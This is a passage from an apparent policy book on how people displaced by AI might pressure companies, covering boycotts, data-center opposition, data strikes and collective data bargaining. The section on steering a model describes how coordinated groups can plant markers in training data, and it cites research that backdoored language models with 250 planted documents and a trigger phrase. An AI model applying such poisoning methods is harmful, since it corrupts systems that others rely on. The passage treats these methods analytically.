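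In the spring of 1970 a few growers signed with the union, and their grapes, sold in boxes marked with its black eagle, brought higher prices than other grapes. The price gap is good evidence that the boycott was working, since union and nonunion grapes reached the shops in the same season. On July 29, Giumarra and more than two dozen other Delano growers signed contracts that paid $1.80 an hour, plus contributions to a health fund. A committee of Catholic bishops had helped bring the two sides together. But the strike had failed to persuade most table-grape growers for nearly five years, so the boycott was probably the main reason they signed.

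The union lost most of these contracts when they expired in 1973 and growers signed with the rival Teamsters instead. After another boycott, California gave farmworkers the right to vote on union representation in 1975. Even at their weakest, though, the pickers were bargaining over work that somebody still had to do. A boycott on behalf of workers displaced by AI would have to demand something else, such as severance pay or a slower rollout.

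### Sales, reputation and the odds of winning

A boycott can hurt a company by reducing its sales or by damaging its reputation with groups such as investors, employees and regulators. The psychologist Monroe Friedman distinguished boycotts aimed at the marketplace from those aimed at the media, which may succeed even if few customers leave.

In *Consumer Boycotts in the United States, 1970–1980* (1985), Friedman identified 90 boycotts and classed about 27 percent as at least partly successful. Many of the 90 had hardly begun. Friedman sorted the groups by whether they were only considering a boycott, had called for one, had organized it or had put pickets outside a shop. Announcing a boycott takes little more than a press release, so a low success rate for all announced boycotts is a poor guide to the chances of one with volunteers in fifty cities.

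Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examines why some companies give in to boycotts, using those that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. King borrows Amenta's idea that a tactic works only in suitable conditions. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press attention and when their reputation had already been declining. Press attention probably matters because executives see bad headlines the same morning, whereas sales figures arrive later and can change for many reasons. But reporters may also pay more attention to boycotts that already look likely to win, in which case King's results would exaggerate the effect of coverage.

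King and Sarah Soule (2007) had earlier examined how protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990 affected share prices. They compared each company's return around the protest with the return predicted from the movement of the whole market. The shares did 0.4 to 1 percent worse than predicted, which would be a loss of $40 million to $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. The gap was larger when the protest concerned workers or consumers.

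Studies that looked only at boycotts disagree about how they affect share prices. Pruitt and Friedman (1986) found that share prices fell after 21 boycotts were announced, but Koku and colleagues (1997) found that they rose slightly on average across 54 boycotts and boycott threats. Investors in the second study may have expected the boycotts to fail or the companies to counter them effectively. Share prices are therefore weak evidence that a typical boycott does much financial harm.

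Most of these studies found their cases in newspapers, which miss many failed boycotts, just as they miss many failed disability protests. Suppose activists launch 100 boycotts and national newspapers cover 20, and that seven of those 20 succeed but only three of the other 80 do. A researcher working from newspapers would report a success rate of 35 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

### When lost sales last

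Researchers with store sales records can measure how a boycott changes purchases instead of relying on news coverage. In June 2011, Israelis used Facebook to organize a boycott of cottage cheese because its price had risen steeply since the government stopped controlling it in 2006. Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017) estimated in *Consumers' Activism* that demand at the start of the boycott would have been 30 percent higher without it. Producers cut prices almost immediately, and prices were still low more than six years later. Shoppers' greater readiness to switch brands could not fully explain the low prices, which suggests that producers feared another boycott or a return of price controls.

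The cheese makers faced an unusually simple demand, which they could meet by changing a price. The boycott was also unlikely to provoke opponents into buying more cottage cheese, as political boycotts often do with their targets' products. In July 2020 the head of Goya, an American food company with many Latino customers, praised President Trump, and calls for a boycott dominated social media. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22 percent, mainly because of new customers in strongly Republican counties, but that the increase disappeared within three weeks. They could not detect a drop in strongly Democratic counties or among Latino customers.

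Bud Light fared worse. Conservatives boycotted it in April 2023 after it worked with a transgender influencer, and the same three researchers found that sales over the next three months were about 28 percent lower than in the same period of earlier years. Its customers could easily switch to a very similar beer, and few liberals bought Bud Light to offset the lost sales.

Tesla lost customers for longer. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022, spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign and ran a federal cost-cutting office in early 2025. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham and colleagues, 2025) compares sales in Democratic and Republican counties. It estimates that without Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold 67 to 83 percent more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025, or roughly 1 million to 1.26 million more. It also estimates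 that his politics raised other makers' sales of electric and hybrid cars by 17 to 22 percent. These estimates assume that the sales gap between the two kinds of county would otherwise have stayed the same, which is a strong assumption because many new electric cars went on sale in those years and Democrats bought most of them.

In April 2025, on the day Tesla reported a 71 percent fall in quarterly profit, Musk said he would spend less time on government work. Lost sales were probably one reason, although his temporary appointment was also close to its legal time limit. Tesla's share price fell by about half between December 2024 and April 2025, then passed its old peak by the end of the year, even though the company sold fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024. Investors were betting on self-driving cars and robots. A boycott puts less pressure on a company whose value depends on products it has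 yet to sell, as is the case for many AI companies.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began asking people to cancel ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower charity Psst, QuitGPT's organizers say they started it because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions of dollars to a pro-Trump fund. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* adds that some supporters objected to the US immigration agency's use of a résumé-screening system built on an OpenAI model. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to classified military networks, just after its rival Anthropic had refused to let the government use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The boycott then spread quickly.

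The campaign's own count grew from 17,000 signed pledges to 1.5 million people who had "taken action" (Farrant, 2026), and later to 4.5 million. These totals do not measure the same thing. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, an intermediate count of 2.5 million included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time.

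The reaction in app data was sharp but small next to ChatGPT's audience. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports figures from the research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, Americans uninstalled the app almost four times as often as the day before. Daily users in the United States fell 13 percent that day and another 5 percent on Sunday. But a tool used at work may well lose users every weekend, and American use was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. On Monday, daily users worldwide rose 3 percent. By May, ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

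OpenAI did change the contract. On March 3, Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that the company was adding explicit bans on using its AI for domestic surveillance. Altman, its chief executive, called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy". The change met part of one QuitGPT demand within days, long before cancellations could have shown up in the company's accounts. If the boycott helped, it probably did so through bad publicity, as King's findings would suggest. But OpenAI also faced criticism from its employees and an unflattering comparison with Anthropic, and nobody has separated the effects of these pressures. The organizers' other main demand, that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, would require the executives to give up much more.

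Many customers moved to another AI company. The number of people paying for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, grew by about 75 percent between January and mid-May, according to card payment data reported by The Next Web. Some of them were probably following the boycott, but ChatGPT was already losing market share. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT* reports that its share of the American market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026. Switching lets someone who objects to military surveillance reward a company that refuses to take part, but a translator who has lost her job gains nothing by moving her subscription to a rival that does the same translations.

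### Customers who leave anyway

The best evidence on who pays for AI comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which studied American credit and debit card payments from January 2021 to April 2026. The full data covered 174 million consumers. The main analysis used 82 million of them and counted only months in which a person made at least 20 payments, to avoid missing purchases on another card (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid for at least one of the four major services, 2.4 percent paid OpenAI and 0.5 percent paid Anthropic. Nearly all paying customers were on plans of $30 a month or less.

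The four companies kept only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers for a year, and switching increased whenever a major new model came out. Egan and colleagues also estimated that people differed greatly in how much they valued AI in general but cared much less about which company supplied it. They were very sensitive to price and increasingly treated the services as interchangeable.

This makes a boycott of one company easy to join, since a boycotter gives up very little, but also harder for the company to notice. Alberto estimates that ChatGPT has about 35 million individual subscribers. If at least 55 percent of them leave each year, OpenAI loses more than 19 million subscribers annually, or over 50,000 a day. The QuitGPT organizers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations, which is about as many as OpenAI would ordinarily lose in four days.

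The table assumes that each subscriber pays $20 a month and compares the yearly loss with the $30 billion in revenue that OpenAI was aiming for in 2026. The second row uses Alberto's scenario, in which 10 million people stop using ChatGPT and 5 percent of them had been paying. The last row assumes that displaced workers had been as likely to subscribe as other Americans.

| Who leaves | Subscribers lost | Yearly loss | Share of $30 billion |
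|---|---|---|---|
| QuitGPT's estimate of its own effect | 200,000 | $48 million | 0.16% |
| 10 million users | 500,000 | $120 million | 0.4% |
| One in ten individual subscribers | 3.5 million | $840 million | 2.8% |
| One million displaced American workers | 24,000 | $5.8 million | 0.02% |

Free users who leave do not reduce subscription income, although the company loses whatever their data were worth to it.

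Consumers also supply a shrinking share of AI companies' revenue. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 75 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60 percent at the start of 2026. For Anthropic the figure was only about 20 percent. Most of the rest comes from businesses and developers, who are harder to persuade to switch. A company that changes supplier may have to retrain staff and repeat its security checks. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa 2026) cites a survey in which the typical seller of business software kept 91 percent of its revenue from existing customers over a year, though that figure covers all kinds of software and measures revenue instead of the number of customers who stayed.

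Losing one institution can cost a company more than losing thousands of individual customers. The QuitGPT organizers describe a supporter at the University of Edinburgh who gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. About 4,200 people would have to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions to cost a supplier that much. Petitioners at a university can also shame its administration, which depends on students and staff.

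Employers that replace workers with AI are a less promising target because they would lose more by giving in. Customers could boycott a bank or a retailer, just as shoppers could avoid a supermarket that sold grapes. But a supermarket that stopped selling grapes gave up only its profit on them. A retailer that saves $50 million a year in wages by using AI will keep using it unless a boycott threatens to cost it more than that.

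### Boycotting without an income

Customers who boycott a company implicitly offer to return if it concedes. Someone who cancels a subscription because he can no longer afford $20 a month cannot make that offer, so his departure gives the company no reason to concede.

Poor people have still won jobs by boycotting companies that sold them necessities and depended on their neighborhood. In 1966, black ministers in Chicago began a campaign called Operation Breadbasket, led by Jesse Jackson. They asked dairies, soft-drink bottlers and supermarkets how many black people they employed, then asked for a specific number of jobs. If a company refused, the ministers told their congregations to stop buying from it. By the campaign's own count, it won about 2,000 jobs in its first fifteen months.

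Families in those neighborhoods had little money, but they spent much of it on food every week, and a dairy could not keep unsold milk until the dispute was over. The companies also needed workers, so hiring a few dozen black employees cost them little. People displaced by AI could apply similar pressure in a town where many of them shop at the same stores. They would find it harder to win jobs, because a company that has just automated its jobs has no vacancies to offer. They might get more by asking a local shop for credit or a landlord for lower rent.

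A boycott can also deprive people of things they need. Resist and Unsubscribe, a campaign that supports QuitGPT, asks people to leave services owned by Amazon, Apple, Google and other large technology companies. It tells them to delete Facebook and WhatsApp but not Instagram, because "we need it to get this message to you". People looking for work may likewise need the AI tools they are asked to boycott.

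Displaced workers would therefore depend on better-off customers, as the grape pickers did. American consumers who earn more than $200,000 a year are 1.7 times as likely to pay for AI as those who earn less than $50,000, according to Egan and colleagues. Some high earners might join a boycott because they expect AI to take their own jobs next, but they would be giving up a tool that helps them keep those jobs for now, a much larger sacrifice than giving up grapes. They could avoid that sacrifice by boycotting one company and using a rival, so organizers would do better to demand something that one AI company could grant and another had already granted, such as a contribution to a fund for displaced workers rather than a promise to stop automating jobs.

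QuitGPT's organizers have since added a campaign aimed at elections. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 groups that asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Brockman. People who have never paid for ChatGPT can also take part.

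## Denying land, power and data to AI companies, 2021–2026

AI companies may come to need few workers, but they will still need land, electricity, water and data. Local governments, state agencies and utilities decide who may build and who gets power and water, and the public produces much of the data. OpenAI can replace the 200,000 subscribers QuitGPT says it drove away, but no AI company can build a data center where the county forbids one.

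A data center is a building full of computers that train AI models and answer users' questions. One that draws 50 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes. A large new campus can draw a gigawatt, twenty times as much.

### How residents stop a data center

A developer usually needs several approvals, and residents can fight each of them:

- Zoning. Developers often want land zoned for farms or houses, and an elected council has to rezone it before anyone can build. Residents fill the hearings and threaten to vote council members out.
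- Permits. State agencies license emissions from generators and discharges of waste water, and the grid operator has to agree to a connection.
- Moratoriums. A town, county or state stops approving data centers for a while so that it can write rules for them.
- Ballot measures. In many places, residents can collect signatures and put a ban or a rezoning to a vote.
- Lawsuits. Opponents look for mistakes in the approval. In August 2025, a judge voided the rezoning for up to 37 data centers beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia because the county had not advertised the hearing properly.

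Most of these methods are legal, cheap and safe for the people who use them. Residents also tend to stay, unlike the members of most movements of unemployed people. By early 2026 the number of opposition groups had about doubled, to 833 in 49 states (Stan 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*).

People object mainly to how a data center would affect the place where they live. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and the noise of cooling systems and generators. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. Some people may come to the hearings because they fear losing a job to AI, but the demands have mostly concerned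 bills, water and land.

### How much have they stopped?

Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed, while Relae, another tracker, counts only cancellations. Relae found 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

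SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, instead checked each project in places with moratoriums. It found that the local moratoriums were likely to delay only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That count excludes the effect of a statewide permit freeze in Texas.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
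|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | 75, worth $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | 45, worth $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Projects canceled | 16, worth $64 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | Audit of October 2026 | Capacity in moratorium areas likely to be delayed | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts |

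SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027, so the delayed projects amount to about 6 percent of one year's construction. These figures can all be right, because a council can refuse a project without having a moratorium. SemiAnalysis's audit could therefore miss most of Relae's cancellations. The dollar figures come from developers' own plans. A developer may pursue several sites for one data center, so losing one does not cancel the investment. None of the sources can include projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

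Many moratoriums also cover places where nobody was about to build. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) cites Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, had not received one either when it banned data centers until 2031. Elsewhere, projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until the moratorium had expired.

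Two of these sources have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Data Center Watch sells reports on political risk, which are worth more if the risk is large. SemiAnalysis sells a forecasting model that predicts very fast growth, so it has a reason to find that moratoriums have little effect. Its audit is still the better guide to how much computing power opponents have delayed, because it checked which approvals each project still needed.

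### State moratoriums

A developer can avoid a county moratorium by building in the next county, but a statewide moratorium closes off many sites at once. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. By that summer, legislators had introduced moratorium bills in 15 states, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. Most of the bills did not advance. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, a bill for a one-year pause died even though its sponsor belonged to the majority party, MultiState reports.

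New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order on July 14 that stops state environmental permits for a year for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported in early December that tougher rules were on their way to Hochul.

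Texas matters much more to the industry. On August 3, the state began auditing the data centers waiting to connect to its grid. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. Developers often build their own gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, and Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, note that the permit freeze also applied to these turbines. In October, Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits to data centers until July 2027.

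Abbott had called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" less than a year earlier. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, demanded a moratorium in July. An August poll found that 57 percent of Texas voters would oppose a data center in their community and 30 percent would support one. Texas had real concerns about its grid and water, and might have ordered an audit anyway. But the sequence fits Piven and Cloward's view that officials concede when they are unsure of their voters.

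Hinojosa won the election in November. She has promised not to approve new permits until the legislature protects households from higher bills, ends subsidies and gives communities a say. The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027, so Barkin and colleagues estimate that the freeze could last between eight months and a year. Texas accounts for about 18 of the 62 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. That is roughly eight times what local moratoriums were likely to delay, although a freeze affects only projects that still need a permit.

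Democrats gained seats across the country, so her victory does not prove that data centers decided the race. In September, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently determined who won. Politicians in both parties still behaved as if it might. Barkin and colleagues looked at 20 nominees for governor in ten important states and found that nine wanted a pause and eleven wanted stricter conditions, with each group split about evenly between the parties.

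### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, American communities held 41 votes on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters favored limits in 40 of the 41 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centers, four of which would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments.

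Nine of the 40 votes were only advisory. The communities that voted were also probably more hostile than average, because a question tends to reach the ballot where people already care about it. Still, an October poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so opposition extended beyond a few towns.

### What communities got for saying yes

Refusing a data center brings in no money, so some communities and states have asked for something in return for accepting one. Under the usual terms, according to Barkin and colleagues, developers pay for the grid upgrades they need, study their water use, change their cooling systems or offer credits toward household electricity bills. Amazon and Google have begun to drop the nondisclosure agreements that kept local officials from telling residents which company wanted to build.

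These terms are usually cheap for the developer. In Australia, AirTrunk offered A$37 million to the community around a planned A$3.7 billion data center, or 1 percent of its cost. A bill that passed Pennsylvania's House would require each data center of 100 megawatts or more to pay $500,000 a year toward poor households' energy bills, according to S&P Global (2026). That would cover $250 grants for 2,000 families. Such a data center costs around a billion dollars to build.

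Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a different kind of condition, which requires developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees. Other places have refused to negotiate at all. In *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, Iceotope complains that councils reject plans even when developers agree to limit noise and recycle cooling water. Iceotope sells cooling equipment, so it would prefer that better engineering settled the matter.

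### Could displaced workers bargain over sites?

The most a town can demand depends on the developer's alternatives. If a site is worth $50 million more to a developer than the next-best site, the town can ask for almost $50 million before the developer leaves. Divided among 10,000 displaced workers, that would be a one-time payment of almost $5,000 each. If the next-best site is only $2 million worse, each worker would get at most $200.

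Towns could therefore win more by acting together, or by getting a state to act for them, since the developer would have fewer other places to build. But each town would be tempted to accept the project for its taxes, which is the same free-rider problem that marchers face. After Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the nearby city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a moratorium, which did nothing to stop the project across the state line.

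Developers can also go abroad. Iceotope argues that money refused in one place moves to another. This is especially plausible for training AI models, since the computers used for training need not be near users. Nobody has shown how much construction American moratoriums have pushed overseas. Some foreign governments restrict data centers too, as Korolov (2026) notes in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*.

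American law also limits what a town can demand in exchange for a building permit. The Supreme Court has ruled that permit conditions, including payments, must relate to the harm the project would do and be roughly proportional to it. A town can charge a developer for a new water main, but it would struggle to justify a charge for jobs lost in another state. It has more freedom when it offers something optional, such as a tax break, or when the developer signs a voluntary agreement.

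Displaced workers may not want to refuse a data center. Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* reports that Governor Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium because it made no exception for a data center planned in Jay, on the site of a mill that had closed in 2023. She expected the project to help the region's economy. Construction unions also often support data centers, because building them employs electricians and pipefitters for years. Hinojosa's plan tries to win over both sides by requiring developers to hire union labor.

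Towns that have lost jobs do not always welcome data centers. Janesville, Wisconsin, lost its General Motors assembly plant in 2008, and a developer wanted to put a data center on the site. In November 2026, voters gave themselves a veto over any project there costing more than $450 million. A finished data center employs far fewer people than a car plant, so a town that wants jobs may do better to set terms than to accept whatever a developer offers.

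Displaced workers would do best as part of a local majority that already wants lower bills and clean water. They could ask the other residents to also demand severance pay or retraining. Those residents would have to want this enough to risk losing the concessions they originally sought.

### Data strikes

In a data strike, people stop supplying the data that a company's models learn from. They might delete their accounts, block tracking or post their work where the company cannot copy it. In 2019, Nicholas Vincent and coauthors studied how effective such strikes are. In 2021 they described a broader set of tactics, "data leverage", which also includes giving data to a competitor and deliberately altering it.

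Withholding data has little effect when a company has plenty of similar data. Suppose a model's error is proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power of −0.1, so that each addition of data helps less. If 10 percent of the data disappears, the error rises by about 1 percent, and if half disappears, it rises by about 7 percent. A data strike would need enormous participation to do much damage, unless the strikers had data that nobody else could supply.

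### How a small group can steer a model

Changing data can be much more powerful than withholding it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied a company that trains a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, on its users' data. Their example is a platform for freelancers that reads resumes and tags each with skills. A group of freelancers agrees to add the same rare marker to their resumes, such as unusual formatting, and to label those resumes with the same skill. If the model learns the association, any freelancer can get the tag by adding the marker.

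Hardt and colleagues proved that the group's success rate S is at least

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

The symbols mean the following:

- α is the group's share of all users.
- ξ (xi) is the largest share of ordinary data that already carries the marker.
- Δ (delta) measures how strongly the ordinary data with the marker points to some other label. It is 1 in the worst case.
- ε (epsilon) measures how far the company's model falls short of the best possible one.

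The formula works because the group only has to outnumber the ordinary users whose data carry the same marker. This example assumes that one ordinary resume in a thousand has the marker, so ξ is 0.001. It also assumes the worst case for Δ, which is 1, and a perfect model, for which ε is 0.

| Group's share of users | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 50.1% |
| 0.5% | 80.1% |
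| 1% | 90.1% |

A group of 1 percent therefore succeeds at least nine times in ten. Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on almost 30,000 real resumes, training a language model more than 2,000 times. Fewer than 100 altered resumes were enough for near-perfect success, because the marker appeared nowhere else. When participants could change only the text and not the skill labels, they needed to alter a few hundred.

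Such a small group largely avoids the free-rider problem, since a few dozen committed people can do the work. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, although people who alter their data may put themselves at risk. For example, a company could remove them from the platform.

Groups acting at the same time can undermine each other. In experiments reported in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group succeeded almost every time on its own, but its success rate fell to nearly 25 percent when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives formulas each group can use to estimate its chances with only partial knowledge of the others' plans. Companies can also defend themselves. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies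 groups that face a company using differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any one person's data affects the model.

These freelancers still work through the platform, and they gain a better tag rather than a payment. To win money, a group would have to threaten to damage a model and offer to stop if the company paid. This would be close to Hobsbawm's collective bargaining by riot and could be a crime. Such damage is technically possible even with general language models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted just 250 documents in models' training data and made the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. But displaced workers would want a company to fund benefits or retraining, and it could deal with the gibberish more cheaply, for example by filtering out the documents.

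### Bargaining over data as a group

Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose a legal alternative in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025). Journalists, researchers, artists and others would give organizations the right to license their work. These organizations would negotiate with AI companies over payment, how the companies may use the data and what they must report. Music licensing already works in a similar way, with societies that license millions of songs at once and share the fees among songwriters.

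People have reason to bargain together over their data because one person's data can easily replace another's. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a collection of medical scans, and a company would pay $100 million for all of them but $99.9 million for any 99. If the other 99 hospitals have already agreed to sell, the last one can get at most $0.1 million. The hospitals would get at most $10 million in total if each bargained from that position, but they could ask for nearly $100 million if they all refused to sell separately.

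Vincent and colleagues add that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. They expect AI to make this worse by making public information easier to exploit. They fear that without bargaining organizations, a few companies will capture most of the value and people will have little reason to produce new information.

American antitrust law may block joint bargaining over data, because independent sellers who agree on a price can be prosecuted for fixing it. Unions are exempt when they bargain over employees' wages, but groups of freelance illustrators or newspapers generally are not. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments for a "safe harbor" that would make joint bargaining over data clearly legal. They also urge people to publish and license their work in ways that keep AI companies from getting it without negotiating.

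Their paper does not test its argument. In the hospital example, each hospital would gain by leaving the group and selling early, which is the main weakness. A seller with unique data may also do better on its own, and some large news publishers have already signed separate deals with AI companies.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The clearest payment so far came from a lawsuit. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books to train Claude. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that training on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without the authors' permission. But he also ruled that Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, had no right to build a permanent library from them. He then let the authors sue on behalf of others whose books Anthropic had pirated.

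That September, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees. Authors generally had to share the money with their publishers.

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. U.S. courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes. At that rate, the books in the settlement could have cost Anthropic about $72 billion. Even the usual minimum of $750 a book would have come to around $360 million. In the decision rule, the authors made E potentially enormous by suing, which required neither a crowd nor public sympathy, and the settlement fixed C at a sum the company could afford.

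They did need a property right and proof that Anthropic had broken the law. The settlement covered only books that met several conditions, including timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Most people's posts, photographs and messages would not qualify. The authors also did not win a right to payment whenever a company trains on their work. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup ruled that this was legal, so a company can do the same for the price of a used copy.

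The payment also did not depend on whether someone had lost work or income. A bestselling author received the same amount for a book as an author whose income had collapsed. A translator or copywriter whom AI had replaced got nothing unless she held rights in one of the books.

### What AI companies can use instead

Refusing to share data affects only models trained afterward, and only if companies cannot find substitutes. It does not remove the data from models already trained on it or delete the copies companies already hold. European privacy law gives people a right to have some personal data deleted, but removing the influence of one person's data from a trained model is difficult.

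AI companies can often replace data that people withhold. Models now generate much of their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Companies also pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write examples and grade models' work. People who have lost their jobs may need that income, so a data strike would face the same problem as a strike in a slump, when employers can easily find replacements.

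People who produce new information have a stronger position. A model has no information about yesterday's council meeting or a new drug trial unless someone has recorded what happened, so reporters and hospitals can withhold their records and ask for payment. But they have this leverage only because their work is still needed. Displaced workers have less to bargain with each year as their knowledge goes out of date.

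Most employees do not own the records of their work. Under American copyright law, what they write as part of their jobs normally belongs to their employer. If a company replaces a customer-service agent with AI, it can train the system on years of her conversations with customers without asking or paying her.

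## Workers displaced by AI as a political group, 2023–2026

A customer-service agent replaced by an AI trained on her old conversations has no labor or data left to withhold. She could still join others who have lost jobs to AI in making demands of the government. The group's influence would depend partly on its size, which nobody knows precisely.

### How many people has AI displaced?

The US government does not count people displaced by AI. Its nearest figure, from a survey with no category for AI, covers workers who lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished their position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) puts the number at 3.3 million for 2023 through 2025, up 746,000 from the previous survey.

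Private counts rely on the reasons companies give. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, had counted 214,218 by the end of November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Either figure is about one layoff for every 800 American workers.

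These counts miss companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave. They can also include jobs that still exist, because companies announce cuts years ahead. For example, Procter & Gamble plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

The reasons employers give for job cuts are not very reliable either. They blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The sixteenfold rise from October to November is too large to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace people, so the count must depend heavily on which companies announced cuts and how they explained them. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, notes suspicions that some companies blame AI for cuts they made to free up cash or reverse overhiring after the pandemic.

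Since March 2025, New York's layoff form has included a box for employers to tick if automation contributed. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in about a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. Companies may be more willing to tell investors that AI is saving money than to tell a regulator that it eliminates jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records, which don't depend on what companies say, to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew about 10 percent in the rest. If each group had started with 100 people, the more exposed group would have ended with 89 and the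 other with 110, a difference of 19 percent relative to the larger group. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The decline among exposed young workers also makes little difference to the national unemployment rate. Tyler Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculates that if all of that decline had turned into unemployment, the rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher. SIEPR finds that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

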